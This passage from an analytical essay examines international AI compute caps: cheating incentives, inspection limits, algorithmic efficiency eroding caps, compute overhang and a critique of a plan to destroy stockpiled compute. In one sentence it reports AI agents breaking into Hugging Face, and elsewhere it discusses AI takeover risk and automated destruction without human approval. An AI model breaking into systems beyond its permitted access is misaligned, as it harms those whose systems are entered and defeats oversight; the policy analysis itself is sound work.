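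Overtaking the leader may not be enough to win, however. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader complies for the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen level of capability, but then has nothing left to copy and advances slowly. The leader still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if it can use its secret lead before the leader resumes, for example to gain a military advantage.

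The small size of a covert programme matters most when the cheat can hide few chips, capability depends mainly on compute and the other members can restart quickly. The fact that rivals have stopped matters most when the pause is long, the cheat starts close to the frontier and even a temporary lead is valuable. A strict cap that lasts for decades is therefore more vulnerable to cheating than a short pause, unless inspections improve over time.

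Covert programmes are also likely to get less scrutiny. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside investigators examined the incident and published their findings. A government hiding a programme would have to conceal such an accident, and its researchers couldn't ask foreign experts for help. Fear of discovery might also make the researchers hurry. But the programme would have no competitor close behind, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead allows a developer to be more careful.

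A secret programme's carelessness matters only if the programme gets far enough to be dangerous. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the programme adds at most 10 percentage points of risk, even if catastrophe always follows. The risk when everyone complies is also 10 percent, so the total is at most 20 percent, half the risk of the race in Gan's game. But the AI Futures Project's estimate of less than 10 percent is for a programme that wins, and a programme might cause a disaster before winning. The estimate is also the group's own judgement about a plan it designed.

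Cheating by both countries is probably the most dangerous case. Mutual cheating remains an equilibrium in Gan's game even with enough monitoring to support a pause, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too. The two would then race in secret, with no outside scrutiny and little idea of how far along the other was. Their smaller programmes would probably delay the danger, but x could most easily exceed the risk of an open race in this case.

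### What inspectors can establish

Inspectors have to check that declared chips are doing only permitted work, and they also have to look for undeclared chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of accounting for the first task. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The owner then tries to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Under the assumptions behind the draft treaty, a centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. If inspectors verify 99 percent of them, the remainder is about 2.6 × 10²³, below the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. If they verify only 95 percent, the remainder is above the limit. Even at 99 percent, the unverified work reaches the limit in about four months, so inspectors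 have to add up unverified work over time and across data centres.

Finding undeclared chips is harder, because a failed search doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Production records at least help estimate the most a country could be hiding. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them, and much of the rest probably can be too. That leaves about a million chips, which is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster but isn't evidence that one exists.

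Several weaker signs of a violation can together make a stronger case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining suppliers' records, satellite and aerial images, and inspections of suspect sites, but concedes that well-hidden or widely dispersed computing would be hard to detect this way. Enforcing a cap that also restricts research requires evidence about people as well as machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms and separates the search for covert projects from the monitoring of declared organisations and chips. It ranks the mechanisms using an informal assessment of their costs and benefits.

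Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even at short notice, if governments have the political will. Most of the technical methods they examine would first need years of research, but until then, giving inspectors physical access can often substitute for technology. The equipment may not be very expensive either. Rodriguez and Cox report estimates for Plan A of single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. But these assessments come from people who want such agreements, and no government has tested the methods against another state determined to cheat.

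### When inspection itself threatens security

Security risks may be a bigger obstacle to inspection than cost. An article in War on the Rocks summarises the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know that the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. A country may therefore refuse inspections even if it intends to comply.

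The problem is serious for AI because one data centre may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. The article points out that an inspector who checks a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the risks of their own treaty.

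Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not this danger. In the main example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and spends 0.86 on monitoring, for a net gain of 0.64. A government that thought inspections would damage its security by more than 0.64 would reject the agreement, even though it is feasible under the formula.

Technology might let inspectors see evidence of compliance and nothing else. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work without revealing secrets. They think one version could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. Rerunning declared work without exposing secrets would need a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". According to the War on the Rocks article, it is a conjecture that any such protections would hold up against a state,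 and better AI analysis would help inspectors both detect violations and infer secrets from harmless-looking records.

The same trade-off helps explain why the 1963 test ban treaty still allowed underground tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation, and Moscow also had to consider what the inspectors might see. The two sides had other disagreements, and they never settled on a complete ban.

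The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground nuclear tests, so countries had no need to hide them. It also let the United States and the Soviet Union keep developing nuclear weapons. A compute cap could make a similar compromise by covering only the training runs that inspectors can reliably detect. Cheating would weaken such a cap less, but the cap would permit more of the work that its supporters fear.

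The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons completely but set up no inspections, and it still has no standing system of verification. The article attributes this partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and partly to the technology itself. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, whereas a missile silo is easy to identify.

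The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme in secret. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had no proof until scientists from the programme began to defect in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The Soviet Union had cheated on a very large scale for most of two decades, and the best evidence came from people who had worked in the programme.

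It is less clear that the treaty made matters worse. Both the Soviet programme and the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons came before the treaty, so without it the Soviet Union would probably still have had a secret programme and a rival that had stopped. A compute cap, by contrast, would be the reason the rival stopped. Violations of a cap would also be easier for inspectors to find, since frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, while biological weapons need little that a vaccine factory doesn't already have. The Soviet case is therefore better evidence that governments will cheat than that they could hide a large AI programme for as long.

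## Progress the cap does not count

A country can obey a compute cap and still end up with a dangerous model if its developers learn to build one with less compute than the cap allows.

### How capability grows under a fixed cap

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine the results of 38 tests into a single scale and express a model's capability on it as

C = k × log F + b

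Here F is training compute, k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. A cap limits F, but b can keep rising. Ho and colleagues estimate that increases in b add about 0.3 units of capability a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. The best models have improved by a total of 0.55 units a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On these figures, models would have improved a little more than half as fast if nobody had used more compute.

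*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests that most of the gains usually credited to better algorithms come from better data. Developers filter their training text more carefully, and they distil larger models into smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of its training compute. Under a cap, developers could keep distilling models trained before it took effect. However, distillation mostly reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities and does little to create new ones.

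A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it do more computation on each question. A cap on training doesn't count those operations. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much on some tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

Developers can also improve existing models by training them further. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single technique of this kind can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit such runs to 10²³ FLOP. That is about 3 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which probably leaves room for useful refinement, but only 0.1 percent of the compute used to train a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP.

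### How long a cap binds

Suppose a dangerous model would take N operations to train today, and the cap allows K. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is N / gᵗ. The cap stops binding when this equals K, so

t = ln(N / K) / ln g

The ratio N / K is the shortfall, the factor by which the cap is too low for the dangerous model.

| Shortfall | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
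|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

How long a cap lasts depends on the logarithm of its strictness, so a much stricter cap lasts only moderately longer. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest limit would last 6.3 years longer than the loosest if efficiency triples each year, but only 1.7 years longer if it grows sixtyfold each year.

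Nobody knows N, so the formula can't give a date for the end of a real cap. It is more useful for models that already exist. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If training efficiency improves more than about threefold a year, a developer in late 2026 could train an equally capable model within the draft treaty's limit.

### Where the growth rates come from

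The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. The rate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. Epoch AI gives the rate's 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5 to 64. Epoch AI also reports an objection by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the study assumes every company has equally good methods at any given time. If they don't, the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

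To obtain the sixfold rate, Ho and colleagues first estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. They then calculated how fast b had risen among the best models and converted that rise into compute. The result depends heavily on which family they use. The two older families imply fourfold and fivefold rates, while the newest implies a twentyfold rate. Their full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

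The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For a given score on a standard index of tests, the paper tracks the least compute used by any model that reached it, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores is sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average is about sixtyfold. Individual scores gave rates from twofold to 30,000-fold.

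A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training explained the result. Removing them lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16, so the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections stand. Companies increasingly tune their models to do well on such tests, and newer models use more computation per answer, which the analysis doesn't count. The critic nonetheless agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for this kind of progress.

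The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study leaves out everything after pre-training. Ho and colleagues exclude models known to be distilled, while MIRI includes them because it wants to know how quickly others can match a capability once someone has reached it. MIRI's overall guess is twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's is tenfold, with an interval of 2 to 50. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

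The higher rates seem right for capabilities that today's best models already have, but they are probably too high for capabilities beyond those models. If a cap stops everyone at the frontier, nobody has a stronger model to distil, or any proof that one is possible. So for the dangerous systems a cap is meant to prevent, a rate of three- to tenfold is a better guess than sixtyfold, unless someone outside the cap builds a stronger model that others can copy.

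### Whether efficiency research needs large amounts of compute

A cap would last longer if it also slowed the discovery of better methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give some reason to expect that it would. They removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

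Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains only when they compared designs at increasing scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimate that efficiency has grown 2.1-fold a year. They attribute 88 percent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute as runs get larger, so limits on compute might substantially slow progress in algorithms. At 2.1-fold a year, that progress would take 6.2 years to make up for a hundredfold shortfall in compute.

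The study's largest model had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the result depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Most of the gains it describes are available at about 10²² FLOP, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would not remove them. It would block only improvements that need runs above the cap.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The draft treaty, which Barnett co-wrote, would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities.

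These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the researchers used more compute than the figures show. But they had little reason to limit their use, and could probably have managed with less. Barnett also counts all innovations equally, so half of the innovations could account for far more or far less than half of the progress. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a moderately strict limit could slow research by 2028, even though it would not have done so in the past.

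The transformer shows how both studies can be right. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips, 1/250 of the level at which the draft treaty starts to monitor training. Yet the transformer accounts for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues find at large scale. A cap would not stop developers from coming up with such an idea, though it might keep them from exploiting it fully or noticing how good it is.

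### Erosion and redirected research

Developers would make AI more efficient even without a cap. This progress shortens the delay a cap causes and so reduces G, the gain from a cap that holds, but it can't make the world worse than it would have been with no pause. The cap itself must cause harm for that to happen. Some opponents of a pause expect it to, arguing that a ban on large runs would push the best researchers towards methods that need little compute, or that split one large run into many small ones.

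Suppose a dangerous model would need 100 times as much compute as today's largest training run, and a cap freezes training at today's level. With no pause, developers would use about five times more compute each year for their largest models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year, the gap would shrink by a factor of 5g a year. Under the cap, only better algorithms would shrink it, so redirecting effort to them would bring the danger forward only if it raised their yearly gain above 5g.

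| Efficiency growth per year | Danger arrives with no pause | Danger arrives under the cap | How much faster efficiency research must go to cancel the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 times |
| 6 | 1.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 times |
| 16 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.6 times |
| 60 | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.4 times |

The last column compares logarithms, so if efficiency grows sixfold a year without the cap, it would have to grow thirtyfold a year under it. That is a large effect for a change in research priorities, especially as companies already have a financial reason to make training cheaper. A smaller effect would still weaken the cap. If redirected research raised the rate from sixfold to tenfold a year, the cap would bind for 2.0 years instead of 2.6.

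The critics' case is strongest when efficiency is already growing very fast, because the cap then delays the danger by only a few months, and a modest speed-up in efficiency research cancels the delay. Their case is also stronger if compute would have grown slowly anyway. Epoch AI reports that models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. If compute only doubled each year with no pause, the speed-up needed at the sixfold rate would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 times. A stricter cap weakens their case. A cap at a hundredth of the compute used in today's largest runs would bring the danger forward only if efficiency research went 3.8 times as fast.

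If a cap redirects research toward more efficient training methods, that research could do harm even if the cap still delays the danger. Developers can use those methods on every chip they own once the cap ends. The methods also make dangerous training possible for more people.

### What chip export controls show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so China is the closest thing to a test of how a chip shortage affects research. Chinese companies became very efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as a nearly state-of-the-art model developed with limited hardware, and concludes that even strict controls would not stifle progress.

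DeepSeek made efficiency gains despite a shortage of chips, but this does not show that the shortage caused them. Companies with plenty of chips made similar gains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does much better on a standard test of knowledge. Epoch AI converts this improvement into an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI also released the first reasoning models. DeepSeek itself developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and even that share is probably too high, since companies tend to cite their own work.

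DeepSeek could also learn from others. Epoch AI does not find it very mysterious that the company came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, because efficiency was improving quickly everywhere and distillation may have helped a lot. The difference between the threefold rate for 2012 to 2023 and MIRI's sixteenfold rate for 2023 to 2025 is weak evidence that the controls sped up progress, because the two studies use different methods and the later one includes reasoning models and distillation.

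Better evidence would come from comparing companies that lost access to chips with similar companies that didn't, before and after the controls began. Barnett considers it plausible that strong limits would steer research towards methods that need less compute, but does not test this. Barnett also suggests that export controls are unlikely to slow such research, because the countries they target already have enough chips for it.

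Export controls left American companies free to build stronger models, which Chinese companies could copy. A global cap that covered everyone would remove that source of help. But export controls also reduce the number of chips available for experiments, whereas a cap on single runs would free the largest companies' chips for thousands of small runs. The Chinese experience therefore makes some redirection believable but does not show how much a global cap would cause.

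### The enforcement breaking point

Falling compute requirements also make a cap harder to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's enforcement breaking point as the amount of compute below which the policy no longer works. They divide enforcement into three tasks: checking the chips in monitored facilities, ensuring that new chips reach such facilities, and finding hidden chips.

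Checking known chips gets more expensive as compute requirements fall but remains possible, because inspectors monitor each chip and can cut the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips also still works, as long as so few factories can make them. The search for hidden chips stops working at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if nobody tries to disguise the building. The table combines these figures with chip prices and speeds from Scher and colleagues.

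| H100-equivalents | Cost of the chips | Training compute in four months | Data centres at least this large | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $310 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | 335 to 1,325 | Rows of cooling towers on a small building |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 10²⁵ FLOP | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 to 30,000 | Almost none, as it fits in a shipping container |

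In a test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts, about the power that 10,000 H100s draw, but missed all four smaller ones. The figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

If a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s and four months to train today, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would let somebody train it with the chips in one container. By the formula above, that gain would take between 1.1 and 4.2 years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per dollar also improves about 1.3-fold a year, so if efficiency triples each year, the cost of a given capability falls almost fourfold a year.

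Proposals for a cap have acknowledged this weakness for years. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a plan for a single international AI project and a moratorium for everyone else, warned that compute thresholds might become unworkable as advanced models got smaller and cheaper.

### Many developers instead of a few

With no pause, the first dangerous model would probably come from one of the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. A cap takes away their advantage, since a company with 100,000 chips has the same legal limit on the size of a training run as a company with 100. Once training becomes efficient enough that a dangerous model needs less compute than the cap allows, thousands of data centres could train one at about the same time.

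Adding developers can raise the overall risk of catastrophe even if each developer becomes safer. If three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 27 percent. Suppose safety research during the pause reduces each developer's chance to 2 percent. The overall risk would still be slightly higher than 27 percent with sixteen developers, and it would reach 64 percent with fifty. Real risks would not be independent, because developers would share methods and mistakes, so the overall risk would rise more slowly as the number of developers grew.

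Efficient methods would eventually reach many developers even without a pause. The cap makes things worse in this way only if the first few companies would otherwise have used their lead to protect everyone from later developers, which is the first-arrival assumption. Someone who rejects that assumption should expect many dangerous developers with or without a cap, and has less reason to blame the cap.

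### The proposed remedies and what they cost

To keep the same capabilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rises. At the sixfold annual rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² within 2.6 years. The cap would then forbid all the training runs that the draft treaty initially allows with approval and monitoring. Inspectors would also have to cover far more sites. Each permanent reduction would need a new agreement between the United States and China, because either could veto it.

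Limits on research would slow the erosion. If they cut efficiency growth from sixfold to twofold a year, a hundredfold shortfall would last 6.6 years instead of 2.6. Koopmanschap and Barten mention research bans as an option but don't estimate how much they would slow progress. If Epoch AI is right that most of the progress comes from better data, a ban on better algorithms would leave most of it untouched, and governments could hardly forbid companies to clean up their data.

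Research bans would also restrict what people may study and publish, and some of the forbidden work would have helped safety. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that few governments monitor algorithmic research today, partly because they fear harming innovation and lack the capacity for oversight. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement as a whole would give up useful AI capabilities and create some risk of authoritarianism, though they think the current race creates a greater one. Their plan to interview researchers would become less effective if AI systems took over the research, which Scher and Thiergart think may happen relatively early.

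Limits on chips would restrict total computing power instead of the size of each training run. Barnett describes two versions, a budget of operations for each period and a ceiling on the hardware a developer may own. Either would also restrict the computing power available to run finished models, which a training cap does not. But the limits would have to be severe, since even a ceiling of eight H100s would have left about half of the innovations Barnett studied possible. Customers who use AI for harmless purposes would also lose computing power.

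Chip controls would also have to cover more hardware over time. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards in home computers. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if one such card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. To keep enforcing the cap, a government would then have to monitor personal computers, which is far more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

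## Compute that accumulates during the pause

Better algorithms let developers get more from each chip, and the number of chips can also grow during a pause. A cap on training runs still lets companies build data centres and fill them with chips that serve customers. If the cap then ended suddenly, they could switch those chips to training immediately. Compute overhang is the capacity that builds up while a cap prevents companies from using it for frontier training.

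### How an overhang builds up

The argument has four steps:

1. A cap stops developers from training larger models.
2. Chipmakers keep producing more and better chips.
3. The cap ends.
4. Developers train on all the accumulated hardware, and capability jumps.

If the stock of AI chips doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it will be 64 times larger after three years. Without a pause, developers would have used that growth in stages and could have studied each generation of models before training the next. After a three-year pause, they could use all of it at once. The danger is the speed of the change. The resulting AI probably wouldn't be more capable than if developers had never paused, since they would have lost three years of work on it. *Pause For Thought* gives the risk of such a sudden jump as one reason why almost nobody in the 2023 debate defended a simple six-month pause.

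Governments could avoid the jump by raising the limit in steps. Belrose doubted that they would, because political pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow as countries outside it caught up. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, thought a pause might be meant to last until slow, permitted growth produced advanced AI, so that nobody would exploit the overhang. He worried that the United States would instead end the pause early when it saw China catching up. An overhang is therefore mainly a problem if the agreement openly ends before it has served its purpose.

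Even if AI systems soon speed up AI research much more than extra chips do, a compute overhang could still be harmful. In Gan's model, research on the same compute is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, while two years of accumulated chips make it only four times as fast. But the two effects multiply, so the accumulated chips would quadruple the speed of a race that automation had already made fast.

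### Other technologies after a pause

Sudden catch-up after a pause seems to be rare. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for technologies that stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while their main inputs kept improving. It found one partial match, the land speed record. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and there was little further progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once they put these in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years. It didn't quite return to its earlier trend, and it soon stalled again.

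The survey suggests three reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they later resumed them under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and researchers, who may not come back. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for an input, work on that input slows too.

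The third reason may not apply to AI chips, because companies would still need them to run existing models. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent, AMD's 4 and Intel's 6, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). One analyst told the newspaper that a pause wouldn't slow growth much. The small falls suggest that investors expected companies to keep buying chips, though investors may instead have doubted that a pause would happen.

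One reader of the survey also objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend on compute, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. If so, few of the survey's cases resemble AI.

The first two reasons apply to a government that ends its own ban, but much less to a treaty that collapses because its members no longer trust each other. Those members would have strong reasons to drop all the limits at once. The naval treaties between the world wars are a closer precedent. They restricted warships until 1936, and the US Navy's tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The survey considered this case at a reader's suggestion and concluded that the tonnage figures were unreliable and that naval growth mostly reflects the international situation. The US would have built many ships for a war with Japan even if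 no treaty had restricted it earlier.

History therefore gives little support to the claim that every pause ends in a jump. But it offers little evidence about the breakdown of an agreement between rivals over a technology that both consider decisive.

### Whether a faster race cancels the benefit

Gan's simulations of a mutual pause already include an overhang, since compute keeps growing while both countries wait. The table shows how much faster the leader then gets through the period if it resumes at full speed. The last column shows the factor by which the total danger, Λ, would have to exceed the model's prediction for the pause to bring no benefit.

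| Length of mutual pause | Leader's development time afterwards | Risk of catastrophe | Extra danger that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 80% | |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 27% | 5 times |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 7% | 23 times |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 2.3% | 69 times |

The last column is needed because the model leaves out much of what critics fear. In the model, each month of fast progress is more dangerous, but fast progress also takes fewer months, so the danger of moving from one level of capability to the next doesn't depend on speed. A faster race is riskier only because it leaves less time for safety research. It also reduces one risk, because developers use each dangerous AI model for less time.

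If sudden progress is dangerous in itself, the risks in the table are too low. After a two-year pause, the race is about three times as fast as it would have been without one, and it would have to be 23 times as dangerous as the model predicts to cancel the pause's benefit. Without the first-arrival assumption, which lets the winner end the danger from both countries, it would have to be only about three times as dangerous as predicted, which is a plausible effect of tripling the speed.

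### Davidson's criticism of Plan A

Plan A would deliberately build up an overhang. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson (2026), compares the accumulated chips to flammable material and an intelligence explosion to the fire. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, and the improved systems then make further improvements faster. Plan A would hold software just short of an intelligence explosion from about 2030 but let total compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

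Davidson cites Plan A's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The next table applies that estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. The last column uses Gan's more cautious assumption that a hundred times as much compute makes research only ten times as fast.

| Agreement breaks down in | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed-up on the Plan A estimate | Length of the explosion | Length on Gan's assumption |
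|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day | 4 days |

On either assumption, people would have very little time to notice a problem and respond.

Unused algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could immediately adopt all the banned ones. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. Any government that feared that a rival might start one would be tempted to start first, so the overhang makes the deal more likely to break down, and more dangerous if it does.

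How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. Davidson grants that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, speeding it up can't make things much worse. But without a deal, a shortage of compute might prevent an explosion, in which case Plan A's extra chips could cause one.

Two invented cases show the effect on the break-even rule. Suppose the risk is 80 percent without a deal, 10 percent if the deal holds and 90 percent if it breaks down. The deal then breaks even at a 12.5 percent chance of holding. If the risk is instead 10 percent without a deal, 2 percent if it holds and 40 percent if it breaks down, the deal breaks even at about a 79 percent chance.

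### The plan to destroy the compute

Plan A accepts much of this. One of its authors writes that a breakdown with so much compute available could easily create more risk than if no slowdown had happened, and considers breakdown a bigger danger than covert programmes. A colleague estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years, while the author puts the chance that a covert programme overtakes the deal, or is about to, at around 20 percent. The author expects a breakdown to turn out slightly better than a successful covert programme, but not by enough to outweigh its higher probability.

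If the chance of breakdown were the same every year, a 50 percent chance over ten years would be about 7 percent a year. A deal signed in 2029 would then have about a one-in-four chance of failing by 2033, when an explosion could already be 25 times as fast.

The authors still want more chips because they think hardware is a safer source of progress than software. Guards can protect a data centre, but an algorithm can leak to a covert programme. More chips would also make it practical to use safer but less efficient designs.

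Plan A would deal with the overhang through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres from the other, but each could destroy its own before they were captured. The chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the other side. If the deal collapsed, each country would fall back on a smaller reserve at home, sized to preserve the pre-deal balance of power.

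Davidson sees three difficulties. A country would have to discover a violation within days, or the explosion might be over. It would also have to destroy the machines before the violator could defend them or copy its models and algorithms elsewhere. And it would have to be willing to carry out the threat, which Davidson considers the hardest part. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking for fear of retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from destroying its rival's data centres, since it would lose its own in return.

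Countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, because the chip factories could soon replace the lost compute and the robots could build new factories. By the late 2030s, this might mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls, and expects far stronger resistance to destruction on this scale.

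Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm would be disastrous. In the hypothetical example in the section on secret violations, more than half of the inspectors' alarms were false.

A breakdown could also leave China much stronger than if there had been no deal. By 2040, Plan A would give the United States 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, compared with 80 and 8 percent before the deal. It would also have made the best algorithms public. The reserves would restore the old ratio of chips only if both countries destroyed the rest of their chips. Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A and thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance.

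### The agreement clock

Accumulating compute can also weaken an agreement that nobody has broken. In Gan's model, both countries stop at the start of the pause with the follower six months behind, and the capability gap stays the same as long as they comply. But the follower's chip stock quadruples every year, so each year doubles the speed at which its own research would run if it began to cheat.

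In the simple catch-up formula, ln(1 + u)/δ, u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research. At the start of the pause, u is 3.9 and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. After a year, the follower's own research would be twice as fast, which halves u to 1.95 and cuts the catch-up time to 8.2 months. After two years, u would be 0.98 and the catch-up time 5.2 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as models improve, gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

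The response window therefore shrinks even though the visible lead doesn't. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

A shorter window also requires more monitoring, until the countries would no longer pay for it. To find that point, set the two sides of the monitoring condition from the section on secret violations equal and solve for the window, with the same payoffs C, T and R for compliance, successful cheating and a race:

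critical window = η × ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / (C − R) = 27 × 0.383 / 1.5 = 6.9 months

The table shows how much sufficient monitoring subtracts from each country's cooperation payoff of 2.5, and how much remains. The payoff from a race is 1.0.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring cost per country | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
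| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. They would then start the race with about nine times as much compute as they had when the pause began.

That date is sensitive to several of the inputs:

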